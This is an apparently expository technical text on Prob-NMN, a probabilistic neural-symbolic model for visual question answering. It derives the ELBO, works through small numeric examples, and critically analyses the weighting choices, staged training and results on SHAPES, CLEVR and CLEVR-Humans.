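Vedantam and colleagues sample from this distribution by drawing programs from the prior, running them on the image and keeping those that return the chosen answer. For the answer "small" on one CLEVR image, a program sampled this way referred to the object in front of a large brown metal object, although the image contained no such object. A prior that depended on the image could have made that program improbable.

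### A bound for questions without programs

For a question without an annotation, training should raise the model's probability of the question, p(x) = Σ_z p(z) p(x | z). To avoid summing over all programs, multiply and divide each term by q(z | x):

log p(x) = log Σ_z q(z | x) · [p(z) p(x | z) / q(z | x)]

This is now the logarithm of an average over programs drawn from q. Because the logarithm's curve bends downwards, the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Therefore

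log p(x) ≥ Σ_z q(z | x) log [p(z) p(x | z) / q(z | x)]

The left side is the log evidence, and the right side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Sampling a few programs from q is enough to estimate the bound. It splits into two parts:

ELBO = E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here E_q is the average over programs drawn from q. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_z q(z) log [q(z) / p(z)], which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The first term is high if the question can be reconstructed from the programs, and the second penalizes programs that have low probability under the prior.

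The size of the gap follows from replacing p(z) p(x | z) with p(x) p(z | x), which is the same quantity:

log p(x) = ELBO + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

The left side does not change when the other networks are held fixed, so raising the ELBO by adjusting q is equivalent to moving q closer to the true posterior, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains.

This example shows the arithmetic with only two programs and invented probabilities. The question is again "Is there a cylinder left of a cube?" One program is correct, and the other has `relate[right]` instead of `relate[left]`.

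| | Program with `left` | Program with `right` |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, p(z) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Reconstruction, p(x \| z) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Inference network, q(z \| x) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Product, p(z) p(x \| z) | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| True posterior, p(z \| x) | 0.882 | 0.118 |

The products add up to p(x) = 0.34, so the log evidence is −1.079 (all logarithms are natural). The average reconstruction term is 0.8 log 0.5 + 0.2 log 0.1 = −1.015, and the divergence of q from the prior is 0.092, so the bound is −1.107. The gap of 0.028 equals the divergence of q from the true posterior.

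The gradient with respect to q again requires REINFORCE, because programs are discrete. The reward for a sampled program is the logarithm inside the bound, log p(x | z) + log p(z) − log q(z | x), which requires neither an image nor an answer. The reward is −0.98 for the `left` program and −1.61 for the `right` one. With the average reward as the baseline, sampling `left` raises its probability and sampling `right` lowers its probability, so both updates improve q. Once q reaches 0.882, both programs have a reward of −1.079, the log evidence, and the updates stop.

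### Two text models with the same structure

The idea of learning a readable latent variable by reconstructing the input came from work on text. In *Language as a Latent Variable*, Miao and Blunsom (2016) compressed long sentences into short ones, using the short sentence as the latent variable. A language model acts as the prior, an inference network forms the short sentence from words in the long one, and another network is trained to reconstruct the long sentence from the short one. The training data includes a small set of sentences with known compressions, which guides the inference network, and a larger set without compressions.

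*StructVAE* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) replaced the short sentence with a formal representation of a sentence's meaning, such as a line of Python or a logical query about flights. Its inference network is a parser that builds a tree according to a grammar, so every tree it completes is well formed. Prob-NMN's symbol-by-symbol generator does not guarantee this. With 5,000 annotated examples of Python code, also learning from unannotated sentences raised the share of exactly correct programs from 63.2% to 65.6%. When every example was annotated, the extra objective lowered accuracy slightly, from 73.7% to 72.3%, which Yin and colleagues attribute to noise from incorrect sampled programs.

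In one example, reconstruction and the prior help correct a parser. The instruction was to split a string called `pks` at the commas and store the result. The parser gave the correct code, `pks.split(',')`, a probability of about 0.09 and the faulty `pks.split + ','` about 0.43. But the instruction was easier to reconstruct from the correct code (a log-probability of −11.39 against −14.87). The correct code also had a much higher log-probability under the prior (−10.24 against −20.41), since Python programmers rarely add a string to a function. After a baseline was subtracted, the reward was 2.05 for the correct code and −2.60 for the faulty code, so the update shifted the parser from the faulty code towards the correct code. When the correct program was among those sampled for an unannotated sentence, it had the highest reward about 80% of the time.

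Prob-NMN adds the image and the answer to this structure. The program has to explain the question and produce the answer when the modules run it.

### Adding the answer

For a question with an image and an answer, the same derivation gives

log p(x, a | i) ≥ E_q[log p(a | z, i) + log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

In the scene without the red cylinder, the correct answer is "no". If the modules give "no" a probability of 0.9 when they run the `left` program and 0.2 when they run the `right` one, the products become 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27 and 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.008. The posterior probability of the `left` program then rises from 0.88 to 0.97.

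The inference network cannot adjust to the changed image, because q(z | x) receives only the question. With q still at 0.8 and 0.2, the log evidence is −1.280 and the bound is −1.513, so the gap is now more than eight times as large. Training can narrow the gap but not close it for every image. If the red cylinder is put back, both programs lead to "yes", and suppose each does so with probability 0.9. The answer then provides no information about which program to prefer, and the posterior stays at 0.88. The same question now has a different posterior for each image, but q has to give the same output for both. The sum of the two bounds is highest when that output is 0.94.

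A network that also received the answer could match both posteriors. *RationalRewards* (2026) takes this approach in a model that judges which of two generated images better fits a request. Its latent variable is a written rationale, and its inference model receives the preferred image as a hint. But a VQA system has to find the program before it knows the answer, so it could not use an inference network that needs the answer as its program generator. In Prob-NMN, answers influence q only by changing its weights during training.

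### Learning from annotated questions

When a question comes with its program, the model can compute log p(x, z) = log p(z) + log p(x | z) directly, without a bound. Maximising this expression would train the reconstruction network to translate programs into English, but the program generator would learn nothing from the annotations because q does not appear in the expression.

Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014) had the same problem with image classification, where the class label is the latent variable for most images (*Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*). Their classifier was the inference network q, which the original objective trained only on unlabeled images. To train it on labeled images too, they added the log-probability of the correct label under q, multiplied by a weight α. They also note that one can derive this term by treating the class probabilities as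 unknown.

Vedantam and colleagues extend that derivation from a single label to a sequence of symbols. At each position *t* of a program, some set of probabilities π_t governs which symbol comes next. Their lemma treats all these sets, together called Π, as a further latent variable. The distribution q(Π | x, z) that approximates it puts all its weight on a single point, namely the probabilities that the inference network outputs. Averaging log p(z | Π) over a single point simply gives log q(z | x), so the missing term appears:

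log p(x, z) ≥ log q(z | x) + log p(x | z) − KL(q(Π | x, z) ‖ p(Π))

However, the last term is infinite. For example, if a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 is squeezed into a part of width *w*, its divergence from the original is log(1/w), which grows without limit as that part shrinks to a point. The lemma therefore proves only the trivial bound that log p(x, z) is at least minus infinity. Vedantam and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the bound useless in practice. They keep the first two terms as an approximation and suggest that a different form of q(Π | x, z) might give a tighter bound.

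The sum of the two remaining terms is not a lower bound. If the `left` program in the example is the annotation, the true value is log(0.6 × 0.5) = −1.204, but log q(z | x) + log p(x | z) = log(0.8 × 0.5) = −0.916, which is larger.

The objective is still sensible without the lemma, because it amounts to ordinary supervised learning in both directions, from question to program and from program to question. Yin and colleagues had already used these two terms, and Miao and Blunsom had used only the first, with a slightly different network that shares weights with the inference network. Vedantam and colleagues present their lemma as a partial justification of both choices. The lemma shows where the terms could come from, but a bound with an infinite penalty gives no reason to expect that maximising the rest of the bound will raise log p(x, z).

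The annotations also tie the symbols to their usual meanings. If `relate[left]` and `relate[right]` were swapped throughout the inference network, the reconstruction network and the modules, the model would reconstruct and answer every question exactly as well as before. If the prior treats the two symbols alike, the bound for unannotated questions would also stay the same. Only an annotated question that mentions left or right makes the swapped version less probable.

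### Three weights and a broken guarantee

The objective that Vedantam and colleagues finally use has three adjustable weights. Each unannotated question contributes

E_q[γ log p(a | z, i) + log p(x | z) − β log q(z | x) + β log p(z)]

and each annotated question contributes

α log q(z | x) + log p(x | z)

| Weight | Applies to | SHAPES | CLEVR | Which values keep a valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
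| α | predicting the annotated program | 100 | 100 | none, since the infinite term is missing |
| β | the divergence of q from the prior | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 or more |
| γ | the answer | 1, 10 or 100, chosen on validation data | 10 | 1 or more |

α balances two gradients of very different size. An annotated question updates q by the gradient of log q(z | x), whereas for an unannotated question REINFORCE multiplies that gradient by the reward minus a baseline. Early in training, the reward is about as large as the number of bits in a program, so without a large α the noisy updates from unannotated questions would outweigh the updates from annotated ones.

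The weight γ compensates for how little information an answer contains. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, and one of CLEVR's 28 possible answers carries fewer than five, while a CLEVR question can be 44 words long. Without extra weight, the answer would have little influence next to the reconstruction term. *Generative Models of Visually Grounded Imagination* (2017), which Vedantam co-wrote, similarly gives more weight to a short list of attributes so that the image does not outweigh it. The bound still holds when γ is above 1, because the log-probability of an answer is never positive and a larger γ cannot raise the total. But the bound becomes very loose. In the example with the answer "no", γ = 10 lowers it from −1.513 to −5.168, while the log evidence stays at −1.280.

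Raising β above 1 also keeps the bound valid, since it enlarges a penalty. Vedantam and colleagues instead set β below 1. In the question-only example, β = 0.1 gives −1.015 − 0.1 × 0.092 = −1.024, which is higher than the log evidence of −1.079. A quantity that can exceed the log evidence can also rise while the log evidence falls, so training no longer has the guarantee that motivated the ELBO.

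They give up the guarantee because a model can reach a good ELBO without useful programs. The reconstruction network writes a question word by word and can predict each word fairly well from the previous ones, even if it ignores the program. If it does ignore the program, the easiest way to raise the ELBO is to make q equal to the prior, which reduces the divergence to zero. The generator then produces plausible programs that have nothing to do with the question. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015) describes this outcome as stable, because a network that ignores the latent variable sends almost no gradient back to the network that produces it. The paper's remedy was to give the divergence penalty a low weight at first and raise it during training.

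Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, explain the problem with information theory. Let D be the average of −log p(x | z), which measures how badly the input is reconstructed, and let R be the average divergence of q from the prior. The average ELBO is then −(D + R). If H is the entropy of the inputs, the information I that the latent variable carries about the input satisfies

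H − D ≤ I ≤ R

Suppose there are only two questions, equally common, and two programs, equally likely under the prior. One model ignores the program and gives each question a probability of one half, so D = 0.693 and R = 0. A second model assigns each question its own program and reconstructs the question perfectly, so D = 0 and R = 0.693. Both have an ELBO of −0.693, although the programs carry no information in the first model and fully identify the question in the second. With β = 0.1, the first model still scores −0.693 but the second scores −0.069, so training favours the informative programs.

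Alemi and colleagues also demonstrated the failure on data they generated from a known process, whose latent variable carried 0.5 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A model trained on the ordinary ELBO reproduced the distribution of the data almost perfectly, but its latent variable carried at most 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model to reach R = 0.5, it recovered a latent variable much like the true one. The results were essentially the same across dozens of random starting points.

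The two text models also use a weight of 0.1, and Miao and Blunsom state that they are no longer optimising the exact bound. Their prior favoured short sentences, so the full penalty risked making the compressions too short to be useful for reconstruction. But when Yin and colleagues removed the prior by setting the weight to zero, their system did worse than the same parser trained on annotations alone. Its accuracy also fell for weights above 0.1. Vedantam and colleagues likewise find that both β = 0 and β = 1 hurt performance, as the next section describes.

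Even a well-chosen β cannot replace the annotations, because programs with `left` and `right` swapped contain just as much information about the question.

On CLEVR, Vedantam and colleagues made two further changes to stabilize training. They divided the log-probabilities by sequence length, because otherwise the model concentrated on long sequences before learning the structure of short ones. This division brings the reconstruction term closer to zero, which is another way the objective can exceed the log evidence. They also applied α to the reconstruction of annotated questions.

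### Training in stages

With the prior fixed, training has three stages:

1. **Question coding** trains the inference network and the reconstruction network on all the questions, with and without annotations. It uses no images or answers.
2. **Module training** freezes the inference network, samples programs from it and trains the modules by backpropagation to make the correct answers more probable.
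3. **Joint training** updates the inference network, the reconstruction network and the modules together, using the full objective.

The stages correspond to the three steps of Johnson and colleagues. *How to train your ProbNMN?*, the documentation for the authors' code, describes module training as the same for both systems. In the first stage, however, Johnson and colleagues learn only from the questions annotated with programs, while Prob-NMN also learns from the far more numerous questions without programs.

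Skipping question coding would bring back the circular dependence that Johnson and colleagues avoid in their first step, in which the generator and the modules each depend on the other already working. For a similar reason, Yin and colleagues trained their parser on annotations before adding the unannotated sentences. A parser with random weights almost never samples a valid program, so there would be nothing worth rewarding.

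Joint training can begin without module training, but the modules then start with random weights, and their output becomes part of the reward for the inference network. In the two-program example with β = 0.1, reconstruction and the prior together give the `left` program a reward 1.51 higher than that of the `right` one. Suppose the untrained modules give the correct answer a probability of 0.5 with the `left` program and 0.6 with the `right` one. With γ = 10, this chance difference adds 10 × log(0.6 / 0.5) = 1.82 to the relative reward of the `right` program, so the wrong program now has the higher reward. Vedantam and colleagues report that the inference network often got worse when its reward came from untrained modules.

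If training stopped after the module stage, the system would work, but the answers would never have influenced its programs. Joint training lets the answers influence the programs without making them the only evidence. On the full scene, both programs lead to "yes" and earn the same reward in Johnson and colleagues' system, but Prob-NMN's reward is still 1.51 higher for the `left` program because the question is easier to reconstruct from it. The annotated questions also remain in the objective until the end, so the generator is penalised if it drifts away from their programs.

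The result still depends on which questions have annotations. The code picks these questions at random, and its documentation recommends running question coding and joint training with at least five to seven random seeds, because a poor selection can slow training.

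## What the probabilistic model achieves with few annotated programs

Vedantam and colleagues tested whether Prob-NMN needs fewer annotations than earlier systems by hiding most of the programs in SHAPES and CLEVR and comparing the model with a baseline. The baseline follows the three steps of Johnson and colleagues, except that its reward in the last step is the log-probability of the correct answer, a finer signal than the original reward of 0 or −1. Unlike Prob-NMN, the baseline has no program prior and does not reconstruct questions.

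### A few dozen annotated questions

SHAPES contains 244 different yes/no questions with an average of 64 images each. Vedantam and colleagues supplied programs for 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the questions (about 12, 24, 37 or 49). The test questions combine familiar words in new ways. The table gives percentages averaged over several random choices of annotated questions, with standard deviations for the test answers.

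| Annotated | System | Program accuracy after question coding | Program accuracy after joint training | Answer accuracy, validation | Answer accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Baseline | 9.3 | 0.0 | 63.1 | 60.1 ± 3.9 |
| 5% | Prob-NMN | 17.1 | 28.1 | 72.5 | 72.0 ± 11.2 |
| 10% | Baseline | 24.3 | 6.3 | 66.5 | 62.0 ± 1.0 |
| 10% | Prob-NMN | 60.2 | 90.6 | 96.9 | 94.5 ± 2.1 |
| 15% | Baseline | 47.7 | 0.0 | 62.4 | 61.3 ± 2.4 |
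| 15% | Prob-NMN | 84.9 | 95.3 | 98.4 | 97.0 ± 0.8 |
| 20% | Baseline | 58.4 | 43.8 | 80.7 | 78.6 ± 19.3 |
| 20% | Prob-NMN | 90.2 | 96.9 | 99.4 | 97.0 ± 1.3 |

With 10% of the questions annotated, Prob-NMN answers 94.5% of the test questions correctly and the baseline answers 62.0%. Vedantam and colleagues report an advantage of 30 to 35 percentage points whenever more than 5% of the questions have programs. That is about right at 10% and 15%, where the gaps are 33 and 36 points, but at 20% the gap is only 18. At 5%, Prob-NMN is 12 points ahead, but the results vary so much that the researchers describe both methods as performing poorly.

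The Prob-NMN paper also cites 63.0% as the score of a conventional network without modules. The number comes from Andreas and colleagues, but in their results it is the score for always giving the more common answer, and the conventional network scored 65.3%. So with up to 15% of the questions annotated, the baseline does no better than always giving the more common answer. The 2015 module network scored 90.6% without any program annotations, and Prob-NMN needs between 12 and 24 annotated questions to exceed that score.

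Joint training often made the baseline's programs worse. With 15% of the programs annotated, the generator wrote 47.7% of programs correctly after the first stage and none after the last. In the last stage it learned only from the answers, which came from modules that were right 69.5% of the time on yes/no questions. Vedantam and colleagues observe that programs tend to deteriorate when module training has gone badly. In the same stage, Prob-NMN's share of correct programs rose from 84.9% to 95.3%.

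The program accuracies after joint training are based on very few questions. The validation set has 1,024 examples, or 16 different questions with 64 images each, so each question accounts for 6.25 percentage points. The reported averages and standard deviations all fit 16 questions and four runs, although the paper describes five. For the baseline at 20%, the average and standard deviation are both 43.75, as they would be if two runs got 14 programs right and two got none. Its answer accuracy on validation, 80.7 ± 18.0, fits the same split, with about 99% in the good runs and 63% in the bad ones. If this reading is correct, 49 annotations are enough for the baseline to learn SHAPES almost as well as Prob-NMN does, but only in about half of its runs.

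The gap also depends on how the modules are designed. In the main experiments, `find[green]` and `find[blue]` have separate weights. Vedantam and colleagues also tried a single `find` module that takes the colour as an input. At 15%, Prob-NMN then scored 97.5% on validation and the baseline scored 80.8%. The baseline gained 18 points from this change and the gap shrank by more than half, though they conclude that the choice does not affect the comparison.

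In one example, with 5% of the questions annotated, Prob-NMN wrote `green` in the program for a question about something blue, and the reconstructed question also had "green" in it. At 10% the program had the right colour and the reconstructed question was partly correct, and at 15% the reconstructed question was fully correct. A user could have noticed the colour mistake by comparing the original question with the reconstructed one, without knowing the correct program. This check would miss a consistent swap, in which the generator writes `green` for "blue" and the reconstruction network turns it back into "blue".

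### One thousand annotations for CLEVR

For CLEVR, Vedantam and colleagues kept the programs for 1,000 training questions, 0.143% of the total, and used the rest without programs. They report averages over 15 runs, measured on 20,000 validation questions.

| | Baseline | Prob-NMN |
|---|---|---|
| Program accuracy after question coding | 62.5 ± 9.8 | 93.2 ± 8.6 |
| Answer accuracy after module training | 79.3 ± 4.0 | 94.4 ± 3.8 |
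| Program accuracy after joint training | 63.1 ± 9.9 | 93.9 ± 8.7 |
| Answer accuracy after joint training | 79.4 ± 4.2 | 95.5 ± 4.2 |
| Answer accuracy on the test set, best run | 75.7 | 97.7 |

Almost all of the difference in program accuracy is present after question coding, before either system has used an image or an answer, so it comes from the unannotated questions and the prior. Joint training adds less than one point of program accuracy to either system. Vedantam and colleagues do not report how often Prob-NMN reconstructs CLEVR questions exactly, because the rate is close to zero. CLEVR has about four wordings for each program template and synonyms for many words, so the network usually writes an equivalent question in different words.

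The test scores are harder to interpret. Each system's score comes from its best run out of 15, yet the baseline's best run scored lower on the test set than its average run did on validation, and the paper doesn't explain why. The 16-point difference between the validation averages is a safer comparison than the 22-point difference on the test set.

Johnson and colleagues needed 18,000 annotations to reach 95.4% and got 88.6% with 9,000, so Prob-NMN, with 1,000, appears to need about a twentieth as many. Part of the difference may come from the modules, since Vedantam and colleagues used a newer design, but the comparison with their own baseline does not have this problem. Other systems have used even fewer annotated programs. Vani and colleagues later used 100, and a system with hand-written operations, described in a later section, used 270.

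### Right answers from programs that do not match

The averages also put bounds on how often each system reached a correct answer through a program that does not match the reference. Let P be the program accuracy and A the answer accuracy on the same questions. Matching programs can produce correct answers on at most a share P of all questions, so programs that do not match must produce them on at least A − P. This share is also at most 1 − P, the share of programs that do not match.

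On CLEVR, the baseline used a non-matching program but still answered correctly on between 16.3% (A − P = 79.38 − 63.08) and 36.9% of all questions. For Prob-NMN, the share is between 1.65% (95.52 − 93.87) and 6.1%.

On CLEVR, the baseline produced a non-matching program for 36.9% of the questions, but still answered at least 44% of these correctly. Guessing may explain much of this. Giving the most common answer for each question type scores 42.1% on CLEVR, so a program with the right final operation but the wrong objects could be right about this often by luck. Guesses are right more often on SHAPES, where every answer is yes or no. With 15% of programs annotated, none of the baseline's programs matched, so its 62.4% accuracy came entirely from non-matching programs.

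Not all of these programs are spurious, because exact matching also rejects equivalent programs. For example, swapping the two inputs of `and` causes a mismatch. One could separate the equivalent programs from the spurious ones by running each predicted program and its reference on many of the exact object lists that CLEVR supplies for its images. Vedantam and colleagues do not report such a test.

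"Probabilistic Neural-Symbolic Models for Interpretable Visual Question Answering" describes Prob-NMN as "right for the right reasons" because its program accuracy is high. High program accuracy is good evidence that the programs express the questions, but not that the modules do what their names suggest.

### What the prior contributes

Vedantam and colleagues usually set β, the weight on the divergence from the prior, to 0.1, but they also tested two other values on SHAPES with 10% of the questions annotated.

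| β | Question reconstruction | Program accuracy after question coding | Final answer accuracy, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.3 | 23.1 | 74.8 ± 17.9 |
| 0.1 | 83.6 | 60.2 | 96.9 ± 2.5 |
| 1 | 8.7 | not reported | 74.5 ± 15.6 |

Without the prior (β = 0), the model reconstructs more questions exactly but generates far fewer correct programs. Reconstruction only requires different questions to get different programs, so the generator can give the symbols arbitrary meanings as long as the reconstruction network learns them. The annotations fix these meanings for 24 questions, but nothing makes the generator use the symbols in the same way for the others. The model's program accuracy is 23.1%, about the same as the 24.3% of the baseline trained only on the annotated questions, so reconstructing the other 90% of the questions did not improve program accuracy.

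A prior trained on well-formed programs assigns low probability to most private codes, so if the generator wrote an arbitrary string of symbols for "Is there a red shape above a circle?", it would probably receive a low reward. The generator does better by combining symbols as real programs do, which makes it easier to apply what it learned from the annotated questions. But setting β to zero removes the whole divergence, including the part that rewards the generator for spreading probability over several programs, so the experiment doesn't show how much each part matters.

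With β = 1, reconstruction falls from 83.6% to 8.7% because the programs carry too little information to recover the questions. Alemi and colleagues explain this failure.

Both extremes still give a higher average answer accuracy than the baseline's 66.5%, though their results vary widely between runs. A value of 0.1 works much better than 0 or 1, but the experiments don't show how sensitive the model is to values in between.

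Vedantam and colleagues also tried training the prior on the real programs from SHAPES, without their questions, instead of the usual simulated programs. With 5% of the questions annotated, question reconstruction was 38.4% with the real programs and 54.9% with the simulated ones. They also report that program accuracy rose from 56.2% to 65.5% in the low-annotation settings, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points on the second figure. These numbers differ from those in the main results for the same settings, and they do not explain why. With more annotations, the simulated programs did slightly worse than the real ones, probably because they include many programs that the questions never need.

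### How scarce the annotations are

The "one thousand annotations" are only the pairs of questions and programs in the training data. Prob-NMN's CLEVR prior was also trained on unpaired programs, which the baseline did not receive. A prior trained on simulated programs worked well on SHAPES, where programs are at most six symbols long and the 1,848 simulated ones probably include those of the test questions. CLEVR's programs are up to 25 symbols long, and Vedantam and colleagues do not report CLEVR results with a prior trained on simulated programs.

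The experiments also relied on annotated programs for validation. On CLEVR, Vedantam and colleagues measured program accuracy on the 20,000 validation questions every 500 training steps. During question coding, they halved the learning rate when program accuracy stopped improving, and they later used program accuracy to choose which runs to report. A user with only 1,000 annotated programs would have to set some aside for these decisions or use answer accuracy instead, which is a poor guide to program accuracy.

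For each set of SHAPES annotations, Vedantam and colleagues ran question coding five times and module training ten times, keeping the best model from each, and then tried three answer weights in joint training. Each result is thus the best outcome of 18 training runs. For CLEVR, they drew 20 sets of 1,000 questions and reported the 15 with the highest program accuracy after question coding. They treated the baseline the same way, so the comparison is fair, but someone who trains either system once should expect a lower score than these averages.

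Even the 15 selected runs varied a lot. Their program accuracy averaged 93.9% with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, at least one run must have been below 83%. The guide to the code, *How to train your ProbNMN?*, recommends random seed 700 to people who are short of time. The seed determines which questions are annotated, so this amounts to recommending a particular set of 1,000. Someone who has not yet written any programs cannot know which set will work well.

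Vedantam and colleagues never annotated CLEVR questions longer than 40 words, partly to keep training stable and partly because a real user would not want to write very long programs. This limit probably matters little, because the longest CLEVR question has 44 words and the settings page for their code, *probnmn.config*, indicates that the longer questions stay in the training data without programs.

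The lack of variety in the questions is a more important limit. Johnson and colleagues built CLEVR from only 90 program templates, so even 1,000 annotations include about 11 examples of each, and the generator mainly has to fill familiar structures with the right colours, shapes and relations. Vani and colleagues use a stricter test by dividing the templates themselves between training and testing. "Is a triangle blue" and "Is a square red" share a template, so a model trained on one has already seen the structure of the other. SHAPES tests new questions, but on a very small scale.

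Language models have not ended the shortage of annotated programs. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) treats GQA as a dataset without annotated reasoning, and trains a language model to write programs for it that locate objects, count them and evaluate the result. A small verifier selects the generated programs that are reliable enough to learn from. The prior and the reconstruction network in Prob-NMN serve a similar purpose by scoring sampled programs.

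### Transfer to questions written by people

Vedantam and colleagues tested whether the gains carry over to less uniform language by running the models trained on CLEVR with 1,000 annotations, without further training, on the 7,202 validation questions of CLEVR-Humans. Prob-NMN answered 50.8% correctly and the baseline 45.5%. Always giving the most frequent answer scores 15.7%. Johnson and colleagues' system scored 54.0% before adaptation, but it was trained with 18 times as many annotations and evaluated on the separate test questions.

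The advantage over the baseline falls from 16 points on CLEVR to 5 on CLEVR-Humans. People wrote the CLEVR-Humans questions, and they use words that CLEVR lacks and ask for operations that its programs cannot express. Learning from more CLEVR questions doesn't help with either problem. Because CLEVR-Humans has no reference programs, the result also doesn't show whether the programs became more legible.

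For these scores, the models did not rely on a single program. They drew 20 programs from the inference network and averaged the answer probabilities:

p(a | x, i) ≈ (1/20) Σₙ p(a | zₙ, i), with each zₙ drawn from q(z | x)

Such averaging should help when a question is ambiguous or unfamiliar. Suppose someone asks about a "box", and the generator gives `filter[cube]` a probability of 0.6 and `filter[cylinder]` 0.4. A single draw picks the wrong shape 40% of the time, but an average over 20 draws will usually favour the answer that follows from the cube. In the experiment, using 20 programs instead of one raised Prob-NMN's accuracy only from 50.3% to 50.8%, and the baseline's by about the same amount. Vedantam and colleagues suspect that the inference network does not represent its uncertainty well. If it gives nearly all the probability to one program even when that program is wrong, most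 of the 20 draws will be that same wrong program.

### Working backwards from an answer

Vedantam and colleagues propose examining the model's reasoning by sampling programs from p(z | a, i), the distribution over programs given an image and an answer. They call the reasoning coherent if the programs that lead to the same answer are consistent with one another, and sensitive if changing the answer meaningfully changes the programs.

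The model samples programs from the prior and keeps those that return the chosen answer when the trained modules run them. The reconstruction network can then turn these programs into questions.

Consider the invented scene with a red cylinder, a green sphere, a blue cube and a grey cylinder from left to right. Suppose the prior contains only four programs, written here as questions, and the modules work perfectly.

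| Program, as a question | Prior | Answer | Probability given "yes" | Probability given "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a cylinder left of a cube? | 0.3 | yes | 0.6 | 0 |
| Is there a sphere left of a cube? | 0.2 | yes | 0.4 | 0 |
| Is there a cube left of a sphere? | 0.3 | no | 0 | 0.6 |
| Is there a sphere right of a cube? | 0.2 | no | 0 | 0.4 |

For the answer "yes", the first two programs remain, and their probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The two programs are coherent because the scene can have both a cylinder and a sphere to the left of the cube. Changing the answer to "no" gives two programs that are false of the scene, so the model is also sensitive.

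Vedantam and colleagues show sampled programs of this kind for a SHAPES model with 20% of the questions annotated and for a CLEVR model with 1,000 annotations. The programs for "yes" and "no" look sensible in both cases. They found the programs for other CLEVR answers harder to interpret. The program for "small", for example, referred to an object missing from the image. Rare answers also take many samples to examine, because few programs from the prior lead to them. They mention that one could train a network to approximate p(z | a, i) directly, but they found simple sampling sufficient.

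Part of the agreement is built into the procedure, because the sampling discards every program that doesn't return the chosen answer, however well or badly the modules work. And if each program always gives the same answer on a given image, no program can be kept for both "yes" and "no". The more informative test is whether the answers are true. Suppose training had swapped the behaviour of `relate[left]` and `relate[right]`, and a scene's only cube was to the right of its only sphere. The programs kept for "yes" would then include "Is there a cube left of a sphere?", and anyone looking at the scene could see that the answer was wrong.

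Other faults would not change the table. Suppose `relate[left]` ignores its input and always returns whatever is in the left half of the image, and `relate[right]` does the same for the right half. If the four objects are evenly spaced, the left half contains the red cylinder and the green sphere, and the right half contains the blue cube and the grey cylinder. All four programs still give the correct answer, so the reasoning would look coherent and sensitive even though neither module computes the relation it is named for. Detecting the fault would require either testing a different scene, such as one with all the objects in the left half, or checking what each module returned.

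The published examples are also selected, and the paper doesn't report how many sampled programs were true of their images. CLEVR would allow such a count, because one can run every sampled program on the exact list of objects and compare the result with the modules' answer. Even a perfect score would reflect only the prior and the modules, because the procedure doesn't use the inference network, which chooses the program when someone asks a question. For the same reason, the method isn't specific to Prob-NMN, and one could train a program prior separately, combine it with the modules of Johnson and colleagues, and examine them in the same way.

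## What happens when only answers select the program

A module network can also learn its programs without program annotations, using only the answers to judge which program is right. How well this works depends on how many wrong programs the answers rule out and whether the modules are learning at the same time.

### How much an answer rules out

Suppose the executor works perfectly and each wrong program gives the correct answer to a yes/no question on half of all images. The probability that a wrong program is correct on all *n* independent images is then 2⁻ⁿ, so about one in 1,000 wrong programs remains after ten images. Even CLEVR's 10^40 possible sequences would be reduced to about one after 133 images. The cylinder question roughly follows this rule, with the first scene reducing the wrong candidate programs from 16 to ten and the second reducing them to four.

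Many wrong programs give the right answer more than half the time. One that agrees with the correct program on 90% of images has a 0.35 probability of agreeing on all of ten images, and it takes 66 images to bring that probability below 0.001. If a wrong program agrees with the correct one on every training image, the answers can't rule it out. For example, if every cube in the training images is blue and nothing else is, `filter[blue]` and `filter[cube]` always return the same objects, and adding more images of this kind doesn't help.

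The number of images per question also matters. SHAPES has about 64, which should be plenty. CLEVR has about 700,000 training questions and 450,000 different programs, so most programs have only one or two answers. Learning is still possible because all questions share one generator and one set of modules. If the modules work and the generator outputs `relate[right]` for "left", it will get many other questions wrong too.

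But if the modules are also learning, they can adapt to a wrong program. Then no number of images is enough to detect a consistent swap of `relate[left]` and `relate[right]` from the answers.

### A network that chooses its modules and their words

In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) tried training the system N2NMN from answers alone. Its program generator, which they call a layout policy, encodes the question with one LSTM and produces a layout with another. For the cylinder question, a suitable layout is `exist(and(find, relocate(find)))`.

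This layout doesn't mention cylinders, cubes or left, because N2NMN has a single `find` module for all objects and properties. Whenever the policy chooses a module, it also gives each word of the question a weight, and modules such as `find` and `relocate` receive the weighted average of the word vectors:

t = Σⱼ αⱼ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the vector for the *j*-th word, and the weights αⱼ add up to one. Ideally, one `find` puts its weight on "cylinder", the other on "cube", and `relocate` on "left". The modules `and`, `or`, `exist` and `count` receive heatmaps but no words.

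Hu and colleagues trained the system in two ways. In the first, they started from random weights and trained the policy with REINFORCE and the modules with backpropagation. In the second, the policy began by imitating layouts from an "expert" while the modules learned to answer questions with those layouts. They then removed the expert, and the system continued to search for better layouts using only the answers. For CLEVR, hand-written rules converted the dataset's own program annotations into the expert layouts, so this version used far more annotations than Prob-NMN.

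On SHAPES, Hu and colleagues report 100% answer accuracy with imitation and 96.19% without it. The gap on CLEVR was much larger. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last four columns are for questions about whether two objects share a property.

| System | All | Counting | Size | Colour | Material | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention network without programs | 68.5 | 52.2 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 51 |
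| N2NMN, answers only | 69.0 | 55.1 | 50.1 | 53.9 | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| N2NMN, imitation | 78.9 | 63.3 | 89.4 | 52.5 | 85.4 | 86.7 |
| N2NMN, imitation and further search | 83.7 | 68.5 | 92.6 | 82.8 | 89.6 | 90.0 |

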